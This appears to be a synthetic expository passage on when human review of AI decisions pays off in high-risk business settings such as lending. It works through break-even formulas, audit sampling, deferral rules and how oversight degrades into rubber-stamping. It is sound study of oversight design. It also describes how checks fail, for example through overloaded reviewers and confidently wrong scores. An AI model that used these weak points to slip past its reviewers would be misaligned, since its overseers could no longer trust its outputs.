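# Human oversight and the choice between autonomous AI and human–AI decisions in high-risk business decisions

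## Autonomous and hybrid decisions, and what oversight can change

Firms use AI systems to decide, or help decide, whom to lend to, what price to charge, where to invest and when to change software that customers depend on. Wrong decisions can cost a great deal, so a firm has to choose whether the system's decision takes effect by itself or waits for a person, and how closely people oversee the system in either case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor the system and intervene when they see a reason to. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

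Suppose a bakery asks its bank for a €200,000 loan to buy new ovens. The bank's model estimates the chance of default from the bakery's accounts and payment history, and uses the estimate to propose a decision. The bank could handle the application in three ways.

Under *full autonomy*, the offer or refusal goes out without anyone at the bank approving it. Under *selective automation*, the model decides the applications it is confident about and passes the rest to a loan officer, so the bakery gets an instant answer if its accounts are very good or very bad and waits if they are in between. Under *human validation*, an officer reads every proposal and accepts, changes or rejects it before the bakery hears anything. Validation is one form of *hybrid arrangement*, in which a person and an AI both contribute to the decision on a case. The officer may add soft information, meaning relevant facts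 that are hard to record as data, such as the owner's explanation that sales fell last spring because roadworks closed the street.

One way to tell autonomy from validation is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build their taxonomy on this question. The officer is a gate if the application stalls without them, and at most a switch, able to stop or redirect the process, if the decision goes out anyway. A veto window, in which the officer has an hour to object before the offer leaves the bank, is a switch by this test, although it feels much like approval to the officer. When comparing outcomes, it seems sensible to count the files the officer opens within the hour as reviewed and the rest as autonomous. Other scales draw similar lines in slightly different places. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026)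 uses a five-level scale from Feng and colleagues. At its "approver" level, the AI needs approval only in specified risk scenarios, and at the "observer" level above it, the user can only monitor.

*Risk* means the size and probability of loss from a wrong decision, where the bank can estimate both. If 4% of approvals like this one turn out wrong and each costs €90,000, the expected loss is €3,600 per approval. *Uncertainty* means that the bank does not know the error rate or the size of the loss. If energy prices have doubled since the bank trained its model, the 4% dates from when ovens were cheaper to run, and nobody knows the current rate.

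*Oversight intensity* has three parts: coverage (the share of cases that someone checks), effort (the time and care per case) and authority (the reviewer's power to change the result). They combine roughly as a product. Let $c$ be the share of the model's wrong proposals that reach a reviewer, $d$ the chance that the reviewer spots the error, and $a$ the chance that the correction stands. The catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, is then

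$$k = c \times d \times a.$$

If review covers 60% of the model's errors, the officer has an even chance of spotting each one, and 90% of corrections stand, then review corrects 27% of the errors. The bank has to weigh this against the officer's wages, the delay, and false overrides, where the officer changes a correct decision.

### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

The claim under examination is that human validation beats full autonomy when risk and uncertainty are high, and that the amount of human oversight changes how much autonomy is worth. The governance literature largely accepts the first part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of AI actions. It advises matching human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval as a system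 proves reliable. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), high-risk or low-confidence actions may require explicit human authorization, while lower-risk tasks run with less supervision.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, develop the idea in the most detail. They score a system on model influence (how much weight its output carries in the decision) and decision consequence (the severity of a possible harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error in time). A three-by-three grid converts the two scores into a risk level. At the highest level, people keep primary authority and the AI only supports them ("human-in-command"). At medium to medium-high risk, a person validates each output before anyone acts on it ("human-in-the-loop"). At low to medium risk, the system runs by itself while people monitor it ("human-on-the-loop").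 In a worked scenario on bank lending, they rate both scores high and put a loan officer or risk manager in command, though elsewhere in the paper they place credit approval under human-in-the-loop review. The difference is slight for the bakery, since an officer makes the final decision either way.

They support this mapping only with three illustrative scenarios: loans, student performance and patient scheduling. The scenarios show that the grid can sort cases, but not that it sorts them correctly, because they don't compare losses with and without the recommended oversight.

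There is also a circularity in the scoring. Model influence depends partly on the arrangement, because an output that takes effect unreviewed has as much influence as an output can have, and an officer with real discretion reduces it. "High-risk systems need human authority" then comes close to saying that where the AI has most sway over serious outcomes, it should have less. That may be good advice, but no experiment could refute it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) offers a way out by splitting expected loss into three factors:

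$$P(F) \times P(H \mid F, A) \times E[S \mid H],$$

the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm at automation level $A$, and the expected severity of the harm. Only the middle factor contains the arrangement. A fair comparison would hold fixed what a wrong loan costs once it goes out, and let the arrangement change only the chance that it goes out. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same line for reversibility: whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and on the practical cost of rolling it back, whoever approved it.

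A second framework gives a different answer for the kind of case the bakery may represent. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), sorts decisions by risk and by ambiguity, meaning how unclear the data leave the answer. People lead only when a decision is both high-risk and ambiguous. When it is high-risk but clear, the AI may act within guardrails while people monitor it and handle exceptions. The briefing's running example is the telecommunications firm One New Zealand, which lets AI agents handle some customer requests under a fixed rule that the customer must never get a wrong price. The firm judged that having a person reply to every question would slow the service without necessarily improving outcomes. Under this framework, a standard loan to a firm with clean accounts could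 go through unreviewed, which Kandikatla and Radeljić's framework would not allow.

Ambiguity in this sense also differs from uncertainty. The accounts may clearly support one answer even though the bank does not know how often such answers have been wrong since energy prices moved. A bank that automated decisions because ambiguity was low could therefore do so at a bad time.

Sebastian and colleagues rely on thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. These interviews are good evidence of how large firms allocate decisions and why they think those allocations are wise, but they do not compare results under different allocations. MIT CISR researchers write in the outline of their follow-up project, *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, that there is limited empirical evidence on how to divide decisions between agents and humans and on what levels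 of autonomy are appropriate.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, use risk and task complexity instead, with more human involvement as risk rises. They draw on other researchers' studies and say their scheme still needs validation in specific domains. One study they cite, by Dai and Singh, does not fit the scheme's link between risk and human involvement well. It examined how to route patients through AI and specialists, and found that AI worked best as a first filter for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones. For patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty was greatest, it was sometimes best to use no AI at all. Comparing only full autonomy with a hybrid would miss that option, because both involve AI.

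In a scenario experiment in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers who read about more complex tasks attached more importance to human checking of AI output (coefficient about 0.15, standard error about 0.05). This is evidence of what managers believe, but it doesn't show whether the checking works.

### Two meanings of "more oversight"

The second half of the claim is about moderation. A moderator is a variable that changes the size or sign of another variable's effect. The effect in question here is that of choosing autonomy over a hybrid, so let

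$$D(o, r) = V_{\text{auto}}(o, r) - V_{\text{hybrid}}(o, r)$$

be the advantage of autonomy at oversight $o$ and risk $r$: the value of full autonomy minus the value of the hybrid arrangement on the same cases. A negative $D$ favours the hybrid. The first half of the claim amounts to saying that $D$ falls below zero when $r$ is large. Oversight moderates the advantage if $D$ changes with $o$ while $r$ stays put. One could go further and claim that a given increase in oversight shifts $D$ by more when risk is high, which is a separate proposition and needs its own evidence.

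A negative $D$ means only that the hybrid beats the AI alone. Synergy is a harder standard because the hybrid must also beat the human alone.

The problem lies in $o$, because full autonomy has no case-level review (checking single decisions before they take effect) but can have plenty of *system-level supervision*, such as a cap on loan size, monitoring of default rates, a monthly audit of past decisions, or a switch that turns the model off. Gaube and colleagues make much the same distinction between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, and systemic oversight, which uses evidence from many cases to redesign or retrain the system. Baum and Laux add that limits set in advance and audits held afterwards act on the decision process. Neither can correct a wrong decision on the current application.

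So "more oversight" could mean more case-level review, $q$, or more system-level supervision, $s$. Written out,

$$D = V_{\text{auto}}(s, r) - V_{\text{hybrid}}(q, s, r),$$

and $q$ is missing from the first term. When the bank raises $q$, the value of autonomy stays where it was, and $D$ moves only because the hybrid got better or worse. On this reading the moderation claim is a claim about the dose of review inside the hybrid, and it contains no news about autonomy. When the bank raises $s$, both terms can move, and the sign of the change in $D$ depends on which moves more.

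Some invented figures make the contrast plain. Suppose the values below are the bank's average gain per application, in euros, after all costs.

| Review in the hybrid | Supervision of both | Full autonomy | Hybrid | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Basic | 100 | 95 | +5 |
| Thorough | Basic | 100 | 108 | −8 |
| Thorough | Tight | 106 | 109 | −3 |

Going from light to thorough review turns an advantage for autonomy into a disadvantage. Tightening supervision with a cap on loan size then restores part of what autonomy lost, because the cap prevents some of the disasters that a thorough officer would have caught anyway. Both changes add oversight, but they have opposite effects on the advantage of autonomy. Tighter supervision need not always favor autonomy, since monitoring that flags which files officers should distrust could help the hybrid more than the model alone.

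The two hypotheses need different tests. To test the dose of review, a researcher can vary coverage, effort or authority among the officers and keep one fully autonomous group as a fixed benchmark. To test supervision, the researcher needs four groups, with autonomous and hybrid decisions each under basic and tight supervision, to see whether the gain from tighter supervision differs between the two arrangements. A survey that scores firms on "strength of human oversight" cannot test either hypothesis, because a cautious bank is likely to have both more reviewers and tighter limits.

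### How the dose of review could matter

Even for the dose of review alone, "changes with oversight" leaves open what the change looks like. At least three shapes are plausible.

The benefit of review could rise steadily, but by smaller and smaller amounts. *Queue & AI* (2026) models teams that check AI drafts this way. Each unit of review removes a constant fraction of the remaining error risk, because early checking finds the easy errors. If ten minutes on a file catches half of the errors, twenty minutes catches three quarters and thirty catches seven eighths, so the last ten minutes catch only a quarter as many errors as the first ten. Reviewers in the model therefore let drafts through unread when the perceived risk is below a threshold, which rises when the team is busy.

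The benefit could also rise and then fall as more actions are referred to a human. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), an automatic guard refers doubtful actions to a human reviewer who tires. Dangerous actions get past the guard if it refers too few, and past the reviewer if it refers so many that the reviewer starts approving without looking. The safest referral rate is therefore below 100%. The paper states that this result follows from its assumption that the reviewer tires and is not a finding about real people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes a decline in scrutiny, which it calls "oversight saturation". Repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful until approval becomes a reflex, often long before any visible failure.

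Limited review time can produce the same hump even without fatigue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs to review, multiplied by the minutes each needs, must fit within the reviewers' available time. An officer with six hours a day for review can handle eighteen files that need twenty minutes each. If the bank sends ninety, each gets four minutes. Coverage rises fivefold while the time per file falls to a fifth, so a bank that reports only coverage will seem to have increased its oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that when patent examiners were promoted and allotted fewer hours per application, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents of lower average validity.

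The third possibility is that review has no effect until it crosses a threshold. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person needs four things to reduce risk reliably: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to keep paying attention) and fitting intentions. An officer who sees only the model's score lacks the knowledge, and spending another half hour on the score will not provide it. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody reads. In such cases $a$ in the product above is zero, so the catch rate is also zero, however large the other two factors are. Their argument is conceptual, so it gives good reason to expect thresholds but cannot show where they lie in a bank.

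Each of these shapes may describe a different part of intensity. Extra minutes probably bring diminishing returns, extra coverage without extra staff may well do harm past some point, and the effect of authority looks most like a threshold. A study that compares only "low" with "high" oversight cannot distinguish between the shapes, and it may find no effect if its two levels fall on opposite sides of the peak of a hump-shaped curve.

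### Oversight on paper

All of this assumes that the review takes place. Baum and Laux count a compulsory signature as a gate, even when signing has become routine, because nothing goes out without it. They also say that occupying the position is not enough, and that the person needs the information, the capacity and the authority to use it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which somebody questions the evidence and the reasoning. According to the literature it surveys, overload or sufficiently fluent output turns substantive review into ceremonial review.

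Firms have reasons to keep a human in the process even when that person has little effect on decisions. The human's presence reassures customers, and it may satisfy a legal duty of oversight or exempt a decision from rules that apply only to fully automated ones. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) give that name to advertising a "human in the loop" who has no evident effect on decisions. They want anyone who claims to have a human in the loop to show what that person changes.

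The correction rate, or the share of a model's proposals that reviewers change, does not by itself show whether the changes improve decisions. Suppose the bakery's bank receives 1,000 proposals from its model, of which 50 are wrong, and its officers change 30. The correction rate is 3% whether they fixed 30 errors, or 60% of the total, or fixed only 10 and replaced 20 correct proposals with wrong decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spend, their training and their freedom to refuse, and adding qualitative reviews of individual cases, because a high correction rate is not the same as good oversight.

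If officers sign everything, they catch no errors and make no false overrides, so the hybrid produces the same loans as the model alone, but later and at greater expense. $D$ is then positive at every level of risk and equals the cost of the signatures. A study that measured oversight by the bank's written policy would count this as a failure of human validation, even though no officer had validated anything.

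## How risk and error rates decide whether checking an AI decision pays

When loan officers do read the files, checking pays if the losses they prevent exceed the combined cost of their false overrides, their time and the delay.

### The break-even condition

Let $e$ be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, and $L$ the loss from an error that nobody corrects. Officers have a catch rate $d$ on the files they review. Their false-override rate $f$ is the share of right decisions that they change, and each such change loses the bank $M$. Review and delay together cost $k$ per case (so $k$ is now a cost, and $d$ is the whole catch rate). With probability $e$ the model is wrong, and the officer then saves $L$ with probability $d$. With probability $1-e$ it is right, and the officer then loses $M$ with probability $f$. The net gain from reviewing one case is

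$$g = e\,d\,L - (1-e)\,f\,M - k.$$

If the bank reviews every case and supervises the model equally closely under both arrangements, $g$ is the hybrid's average lead over full autonomy, so $D = -g$. Setting $g$ to zero gives the error rate above which review pays:

$$e^* = \frac{fM + k}{dL + fM}.$$

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar core model. The benefit of checking is again proportional to the AI's error rate, and a worker who detects an error redoes the task, which may also fail. The model omits false overrides, where a checker replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Raising the stakes can therefore only strengthen the case for checking in this model, but that no longer follows when $f$ is above zero.

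The following figures are illustrative. Light review catches 30% of errors, overturns 1% of correct decisions and costs €50. Deep review catches 80%, overturns 3% and costs €600.

| AI error rate | Loss from a missed error ($L$) | Loss from a false override ($M$) | Gain from light review | Gain from deep review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €100,000 | €20,000 | +€1,260 | +€2,830 |
| 0.5% | €100,000 | €20,000 | −€99 | −€797 |
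| 0.5% | €1,000,000 | €20,000 | +€1,251 | +€2,803 |
| 0.5% | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | −€540 | −€2,570 |

At a 5% error rate, light review prevents €1,500 of losses per case, causes €190 of new losses by overriding correct decisions, and costs €50. At a 0.5% error rate, it prevents only €150 of losses, while the losses from false overrides rise slightly because more of the AI's decisions are correct. This comparison favours review because it assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors at both rates, whereas people who rarely see errors tend to check less carefully.

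Multiplying $L$ by ten rescues review, and multiplying $M$ by ten as well sinks it again. If both losses grow together, the only thing that changes is that the cost of the officer's time matters less. Ignoring that cost, review pays when

$$\frac{L}{M} > \frac{(1-e)\,f}{e\,d}.$$

At an error rate of 0.5%, light review is worthwhile if a missed error costs at least 6.6 times as much as a false override, and deep review if it costs at least 7.5 times as much. At an error rate of 5%, either is worthwhile if a missed error costs at least about 0.7 times as much as a false override. The claim that "high stakes favour human validation" therefore holds when missed errors cost much more than false overrides, or when the AI is often wrong. A risk grid like that of Kandikatla and Radeljić scores the harm an AI's output could do but not the harm a reviewer could do, so it would treat the last two rows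 alike.

Deep review makes the gain or loss bigger in all four rows, but that result depends on the numbers chosen. With the losses in the first two rows, light review breaks even at an error rate of 0.83% and deep review at 1.49%. At 1%, light review gains €52 per case and deep review loses €394. Deep review becomes the better of the two only above about 1.9%. A bank with a fairly good model could therefore be right to check the model's decisions but check them too thoroughly.

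### Which mistake costs more

The values of $L$ and $M$ depend on what the model proposes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for this in its rule for referring cases to people, which assigns the cost of a false alarm to a wrong "yes" and the cost of a miss to a wrong "no". In lending, these costs can differ greatly. Suppose a bad loan loses the bank €90,000 and a good one earns it €6,000. When the model proposes approval, a missed error costs €90,000 and a false override costs €6,000. When it proposes refusal, the amounts are reversed. Light review then breaks even at an error rate of 0.4% on approvals and 35% on refusals.

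A bank may well turn away that many sound borrowers, but it is unlikely to find out, because it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The same trade-off applies to changes to live software. Blocking a harmless update delays it by a day, while letting a faulty one through may take down a payment service, so checking seems to carry little risk by comparison. But if the update closes a security hole that attackers are already using, wrongly blocking it could do as much harm as an outage.

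Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call the work of determining these amounts judgment and distinguish it from prediction. For example, a bank may have to decide whether to accept a card payment that could be fraudulent. Unless it knows whether the payment is fraudulent, it has to work out what it would lose by refusing an honest customer and what it would lose by paying a thief, which takes time and effort. They assume that only people can do this, so even a fully autonomous system depends on people to judge the losses, once in advance instead of case by case.

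The catch rate and the false-override rate have to come from records, but ordinary review logs often omit them. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording separately the errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct outputs they change needlessly and the unclear cases they pass on. Published studies have similar gaps. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies a related break-even calculation to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be beyond its abilities. Consultants given a short introduction to prompting saved 11.5 minutes but were right 24.5 percentage points less often than those without the tool, so using it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work. This calculation is possible only where a study reports quality as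 an error rate.

### What uncertainty adds

Uncertainty about the error rate is, by itself, a weaker reason for human review than people often assume. Because $g$ is linear in $e$, a bank that can absorb its losses should base the decision on its average estimate of the error rate, however wide the range around it. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, the expected gain from review is the same as if the bank knew the rate to be 1%.

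Uncertainty can make the average estimate wrong. If the rise in energy prices has pushed the error rate on loans like the bakery's above 4%, a bank that still uses the old figure will review too little. *Counting the Bandages* demonstrates this on a small scale with AI systems that reviewed other systems' drafts. When told the true error rate, the reviewers checked either nearly everything or nothing, and switched near the rate at which checking broke even. When the true rate was 30% but the instructions gave 3%, they checked less and let more errors through. Human reviewers may not switch so sharply, but a wrong figure can mislead any reviewer who weighs effort against risk.

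Errors may also occur together. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans a year and expects 0.5% of them to be wrong, losing €100,000 on each. If the errors are unrelated, it can plan for about fifty a year. But the same average could come from a model that makes no errors in most years but has a one-in-ten chance each year of a fault that makes 5% of that year's loans wrong. The bank would then lose €50 million in any year when the fault occurred.

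Review still loses money on average, €99 per loan for light review and €797 for deep review, but it now works like insurance. Light review costs €2.5 million in a good year and reduces the loss in a bad year to €37.4 million. Deep review costs €12 million in a good year and reduces the bad year's loss to €21.7 million. If a loss of €30 million would close the bank, deep review may be worth paying for even though it loses about €8 million a year on average.

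Reviewing every loan may not be the cheapest insurance, though. A repeated fault is easier to find than scattered errors, because each faulty loan offers another chance to notice it. If officers lightly check a random tenth of the loans, then by the two-thousandth loan of a bad year they will have caught three faulty ones on average, with a probability of about 95% of having caught at least one. A bank that recognises the pattern and switches the model off at that point has made about 100 bad loans instead of 500. In a good year the checking costs €250,000. This system-level supervision does the job of case-level review at a tenth of the price, but if the faulty files look sound to every officer, neither helps until the borrowers stop paying.

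### What sampled checks can establish

Random checks also show whether review is worth its cost. Suppose experts examine $n$ randomly chosen decisions thoroughly and find no errors. The 95% upper bound $u$ on the error rate is the rate at which such a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05.$$

For 300 checks, $u$ is 0.99%. It is approximately three divided by the number of checks. Lonkar proves that the bound never reaches zero, however many checks in a row find no errors.

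With the losses in the first two rows of the table, a bound of 0.99% is low enough to drop deep review, which breaks even at 1.49%, but not light review, which breaks even at 0.83%. Dropping light review would take 361 clean checks.

A clean sample is also hard to get. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 checks, and a single error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every error. If they catch only 30%, as in light review, 300 clean checks are compatible with an error rate of 3.3%.

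The sample describes the past, too. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies this problem in fraud departments, where a wrong approval may surface only after a dispute or an investigation. Deng proves that no record of past checks can by itself limit the current error rate. The proof imagines two worlds that agree on everything the firm has observed so far. In one of them every current automated decision is right, and in the other every one is wrong. The firm would do the same in both, so it needs an assumption about how fast the error rate can change. If $\alpha$ is the highest error rate the firm will accept, $\rho$ the rise it allows for since the checks, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of being misled, the number of clean checks it needs is

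$$n = \frac{\log \delta}{\log\,[1-(\alpha-\rho)]},$$

rounded up. Showing that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean checks if nothing changes and 598 if the rate may have risen by half a point. If it may have risen by a full point, no number is enough.

Deng tested the method on historical fraud data with simulated audits. When the method assumed that the error rate would not drift, it automated 84% of online payments, 67% of card transactions and 81% of cryptocurrency transactions. Allowing for a rise each period of 2.5% of the accepted limit cut these shares to 5%, 5% and 60%, and allowing for 10% cut all three to zero. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, automation stayed above 99% throughout, so no single allowance suits every business. For the online payments, when 5% of cases were audited, people had to review 27% of all cases, including the audits.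 Auditing 10% reduced their load to 23% because the firm had more evidence to justify automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 38% because the audits used up the time that automation was meant to free.

A low error rate can also come with a large loss. In the card data, fraud's share of the money the system approved was about three times its share of the transactions approved. The bank needs to bound $e \times L$, but counting errors bounds only $e$.

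### Sending only some cases to people

So far the bank has reviewed everything or a random sample. Selective automation applies the break-even test to each case. Let $r(x)$ be the estimated chance that the model is wrong on case $x$. A person should see the case if

$$r(x)\,d\,L(x) - (1-r(x))\,f\,M(x) > k.$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being wrong on a €5,000 loan and a 1% chance on a €500,000 loan. If a missed error costs the whole loan and a false override costs a fifth of it, deep review loses €227 on the small loan and gains €430 on the large one. A rule that referred only the cases on which the model was least confident would wrongly send the small loan to review and skip the large one. This is why Lonkar routes cases by expected loss instead of using a single confidence threshold.

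If the estimates are right, this rule does at least as well as reviewing every decision or reviewing none, because it calls for review only where review is worthwhile. It could therefore remove the need to choose between autonomy and validation for a whole class of decisions, and experiments can test whether it does.

Departments have a fixed number of reviewers, so several designs start from a budget. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* ranks cases by expected saving, after allowing for reviewers' mistakes, and refers them in that order until the budget runs out or the saving reaches zero. Each additional reviewer therefore saves less than the one before. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets two cut-offs on the model's score, accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Its basic version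 maximises the number of correct decisions, but the paper notes that a firm could weight errors by cost instead. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) calculates the highest price per review at which referring ambiguous cases still lowers total cost.

Agrawal and colleagues speculate that people might handle only the situations between the common and the very rare. Machines can handle common situations because somebody has already worked out what to do in them. Machines might also handle very rare ones, because nobody knows a better response than a safe default, and a machine can apply that. For a loan, the default is refusal, which is safe for the bank but may harm the bakery that applied.

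### Choosing the rule from expert evaluations

All these rules require a trustworthy estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show how a firm can manage without such an estimate for individual cases. They study systems in which one AI model answers a question, a second model scores the answer between 0 and 1 and gives feedback, and the first revises. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. The first answer to reach the minimum score goes out without human review, and if none reaches it, a human expert takes over the task.

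Before deployment, the firm runs the system on pilot tasks, and experts judge the answers that each candidate rule would have released. For each rule, the method calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the rule's true error rate were exactly at the firm's limit. It approves a rule only if this probability is very small, after correcting for testing many rules at once, and then picks the approved rule that automates the most. If it approves none, people do all the tasks. This guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the chosen rule keeps the error rate among released answers within the limit.

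Cho and Sun tested this method on 8,495 questions about company reports. One question asks for the growth in a division's service sales in the year when its product sales peaked, so picking the wrong year gives a plausible but wrong answer. The firm's limit was an error rate of 5%, to be met with 90% confidence. After ten attempts the system answered 88.65% of the questions correctly, so releasing every answer would have exceeded the limit. The method automated an average of 2.5% of new questions with 1,000 expert evaluations and 24.2% with 5,000. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong in both cases. Most of the difference in automation came from the amount of evidence. The best rule, a perfect score within ten attempts, was available from the start, but with 1,000 evaluations the method could not approve any rule in 27 of 30 trial runs.

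The number of evaluations needed for that evidence rises steeply as the AI's error rate approaches the limit. In a simulation with a 10% limit, a system with a 5% error rate needed 600 evaluations to reach its automation target reliably, while one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. Cho and Sun also prove that better sampling cannot avoid this growth. In the company-reports study, if an evaluation takes an expert as long as a task, automation saves as much expert time as 5,000 evaluations take after about 20,700 tasks.

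The guarantee lasts that long only if both AI models stay as they were in the pilot and the tasks keep coming from the same population. A software update from the supplier breaks the first condition, and a jump in energy prices may break the second. The method also treats the expert's verdict as correct, even when it is wrong. In the case study, the verdicts came mostly from the benchmark's grading program, which Cho and Sun revised and checked against the source reports. They dropped 377 questions whose answers they could not establish reliably. A bank cannot drop its unclear applications, so its experts would probably disagree more often.

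The method also takes the choice of a 5% limit as given. An error rate of 1.2% is well within that limit, but if a missed error costs €100,000 and a false override costs €20,000, light review of the released answers would still gain about €112 per answer. A firm that wanted to minimise its losses would derive the limit from its break-even rate.

### Confident and wrong

Under a rule based on confidence, nobody checks wrong answers that the system scores highly. In one of Cho and Sun's comparisons, the system released an answer only after the scoring model had given at least 0.95 five times in a row, and 5.7% of the released answers were still wrong. In their results for 1,476 harder questions, 13.5% of the answers that scored at least 0.90 on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached that score on a later attempt. Trying again seems to have produced answers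 that scored well without being right. Only a perfect score was a good sign that an answer was right, with an error rate of 1.5% on the harder questions.

Expert evaluations therefore partly fix the weakness, because they show which scores are reliable. They cannot find the remaining errors case by case, and the error limit applies only to the average. Suppose a bank with a 5% error limit releases 10,000 decisions, of which 1.2% are wrong. If all 120 errors are in decisions about 200 bakeries whose energy costs the model misreads, the bank meets its limit but gets 60% of the bakery decisions wrong.

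Finding such a group requires checks that don't depend on the system's own output. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, where an AI flags payments for people to review. Even an AI that flags every error it can detect misses whole types of error. When the AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining this with ordinary review of unflagged cases. These results come from a model with assumed detection rates, but the reason for the difference is general: ordinary review can catch errors that the AI cannot flag.

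People can also mark in advance the kinds of case on which they trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 crowdworkers write keyword rules for when to act on a model's judgment that an online comment was toxic. The stakes were low, but high-risk business decisions pose the same problem of when to trust a model. When the model was trained on comments from the same community, combining it with the workers' rules beat both the model alone and keyword rules without a model. When it was trained on different data, the combination still beat the model alone, but not keyword rules without a model.

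## Models of what human reviewers know and how hard they look

The officer's catch rate depends on what the officer knows that the AI doesn't and on how hard the officer looks, but the break-even formula treats it as a fixed number.

Suppose the bank's AI gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and an officer working alone would get 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the officer would be right on about 45 of the 50 applications the AI gets wrong, and so could catch at most 90% of its errors. If the same misleading accounts fool both, the officer might be right on only ten, and could catch at most 20%. The officer's overall accuracy is 90% in both cases.

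### Evidence that the officer and the AI share

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a theory around this dependence. A person wants to estimate an unknown quantity $Y$, such as what a loan will earn or lose, and has a signal $H$, which stands for everything they have learned about it. The AI supplies another signal, $A$. The value of a signal $S$ is how much it can reduce the expected loss if someone makes the best possible use of it:

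$$v(S) = L_0 - L_S,$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest expected loss without any signal and $L_S$ the lowest with it. The marginal value of the AI's signal to a person who already has $H$ is

$$v(A \mid H) = v(A, H) - v(H).$$

This measures what the AI adds to the officer, but a bank choosing between autonomy and validation needs to know what the officer adds to the AI, $v(H \mid A)$.

Standalone performance is a poor guide to either quantity. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has only a 6.5% chance of being ill, but if both flag the patient on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. If treatment requires a fairly confident diagnosis, each signal may be nearly worthless alone but very valuable when combined with the other. But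 an AI that summarises an X-ray the doctor has already read adds almost nothing, however accurate it is.

Amin and colleagues measure the redundancy by treating both signals as averages of many small, independent pieces of evidence. The overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has.

A simple example shows why overlap matters. Let $Y$ have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before anyone looks at the file, and let the AI and the officer each see a signal equal to $Y$ plus noise with a variance of 1. With either signal alone, the best estimate is half the signal, and the expected squared error is 1/2. With both signals, if their noise is independent, the best estimate is a third of their sum, and the expected squared error falls to 1/3.

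Now suppose both read the same accounts, so that $H$ and $A$ are a single signal, $X = Y + \varepsilon$. An officer who takes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation still uses a third of the sum, which is now $2X/3$. The mistake in the estimate is

$$Y - \tfrac{2}{3}X = \tfrac{1}{3}Y - \tfrac{2}{3}\varepsilon,$$

and its expected square is $1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9$. The officer has counted the accounts twice, and the result is worse than either the officer or the AI would have achieved alone.

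This mistake is called correlation neglect. For a person who makes it, Amin and colleagues derive an expected error of

$$\frac{T + 2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

Here $\tau_A$ is the precision of the AI's signal (one divided by the variance of its noise), and $T$ is the sum of the precisions of the AI's signal, the person's signal and the prior. In the small case all three precisions equal 1, so $T$ is 3. At an overlap of 50%, the error is 4/9, so the officer still improves on the AI despite some double counting. When the overlap exceeds 75%, the AI does better alone.

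### What changes as the AI improves

Amin and colleagues then hold the overlap fixed and increase the AI's precision. This produces one of three patterns, depending on the overlap. The thresholds below come from their formulas, with the precision of the prior and the human signal both set to 1.
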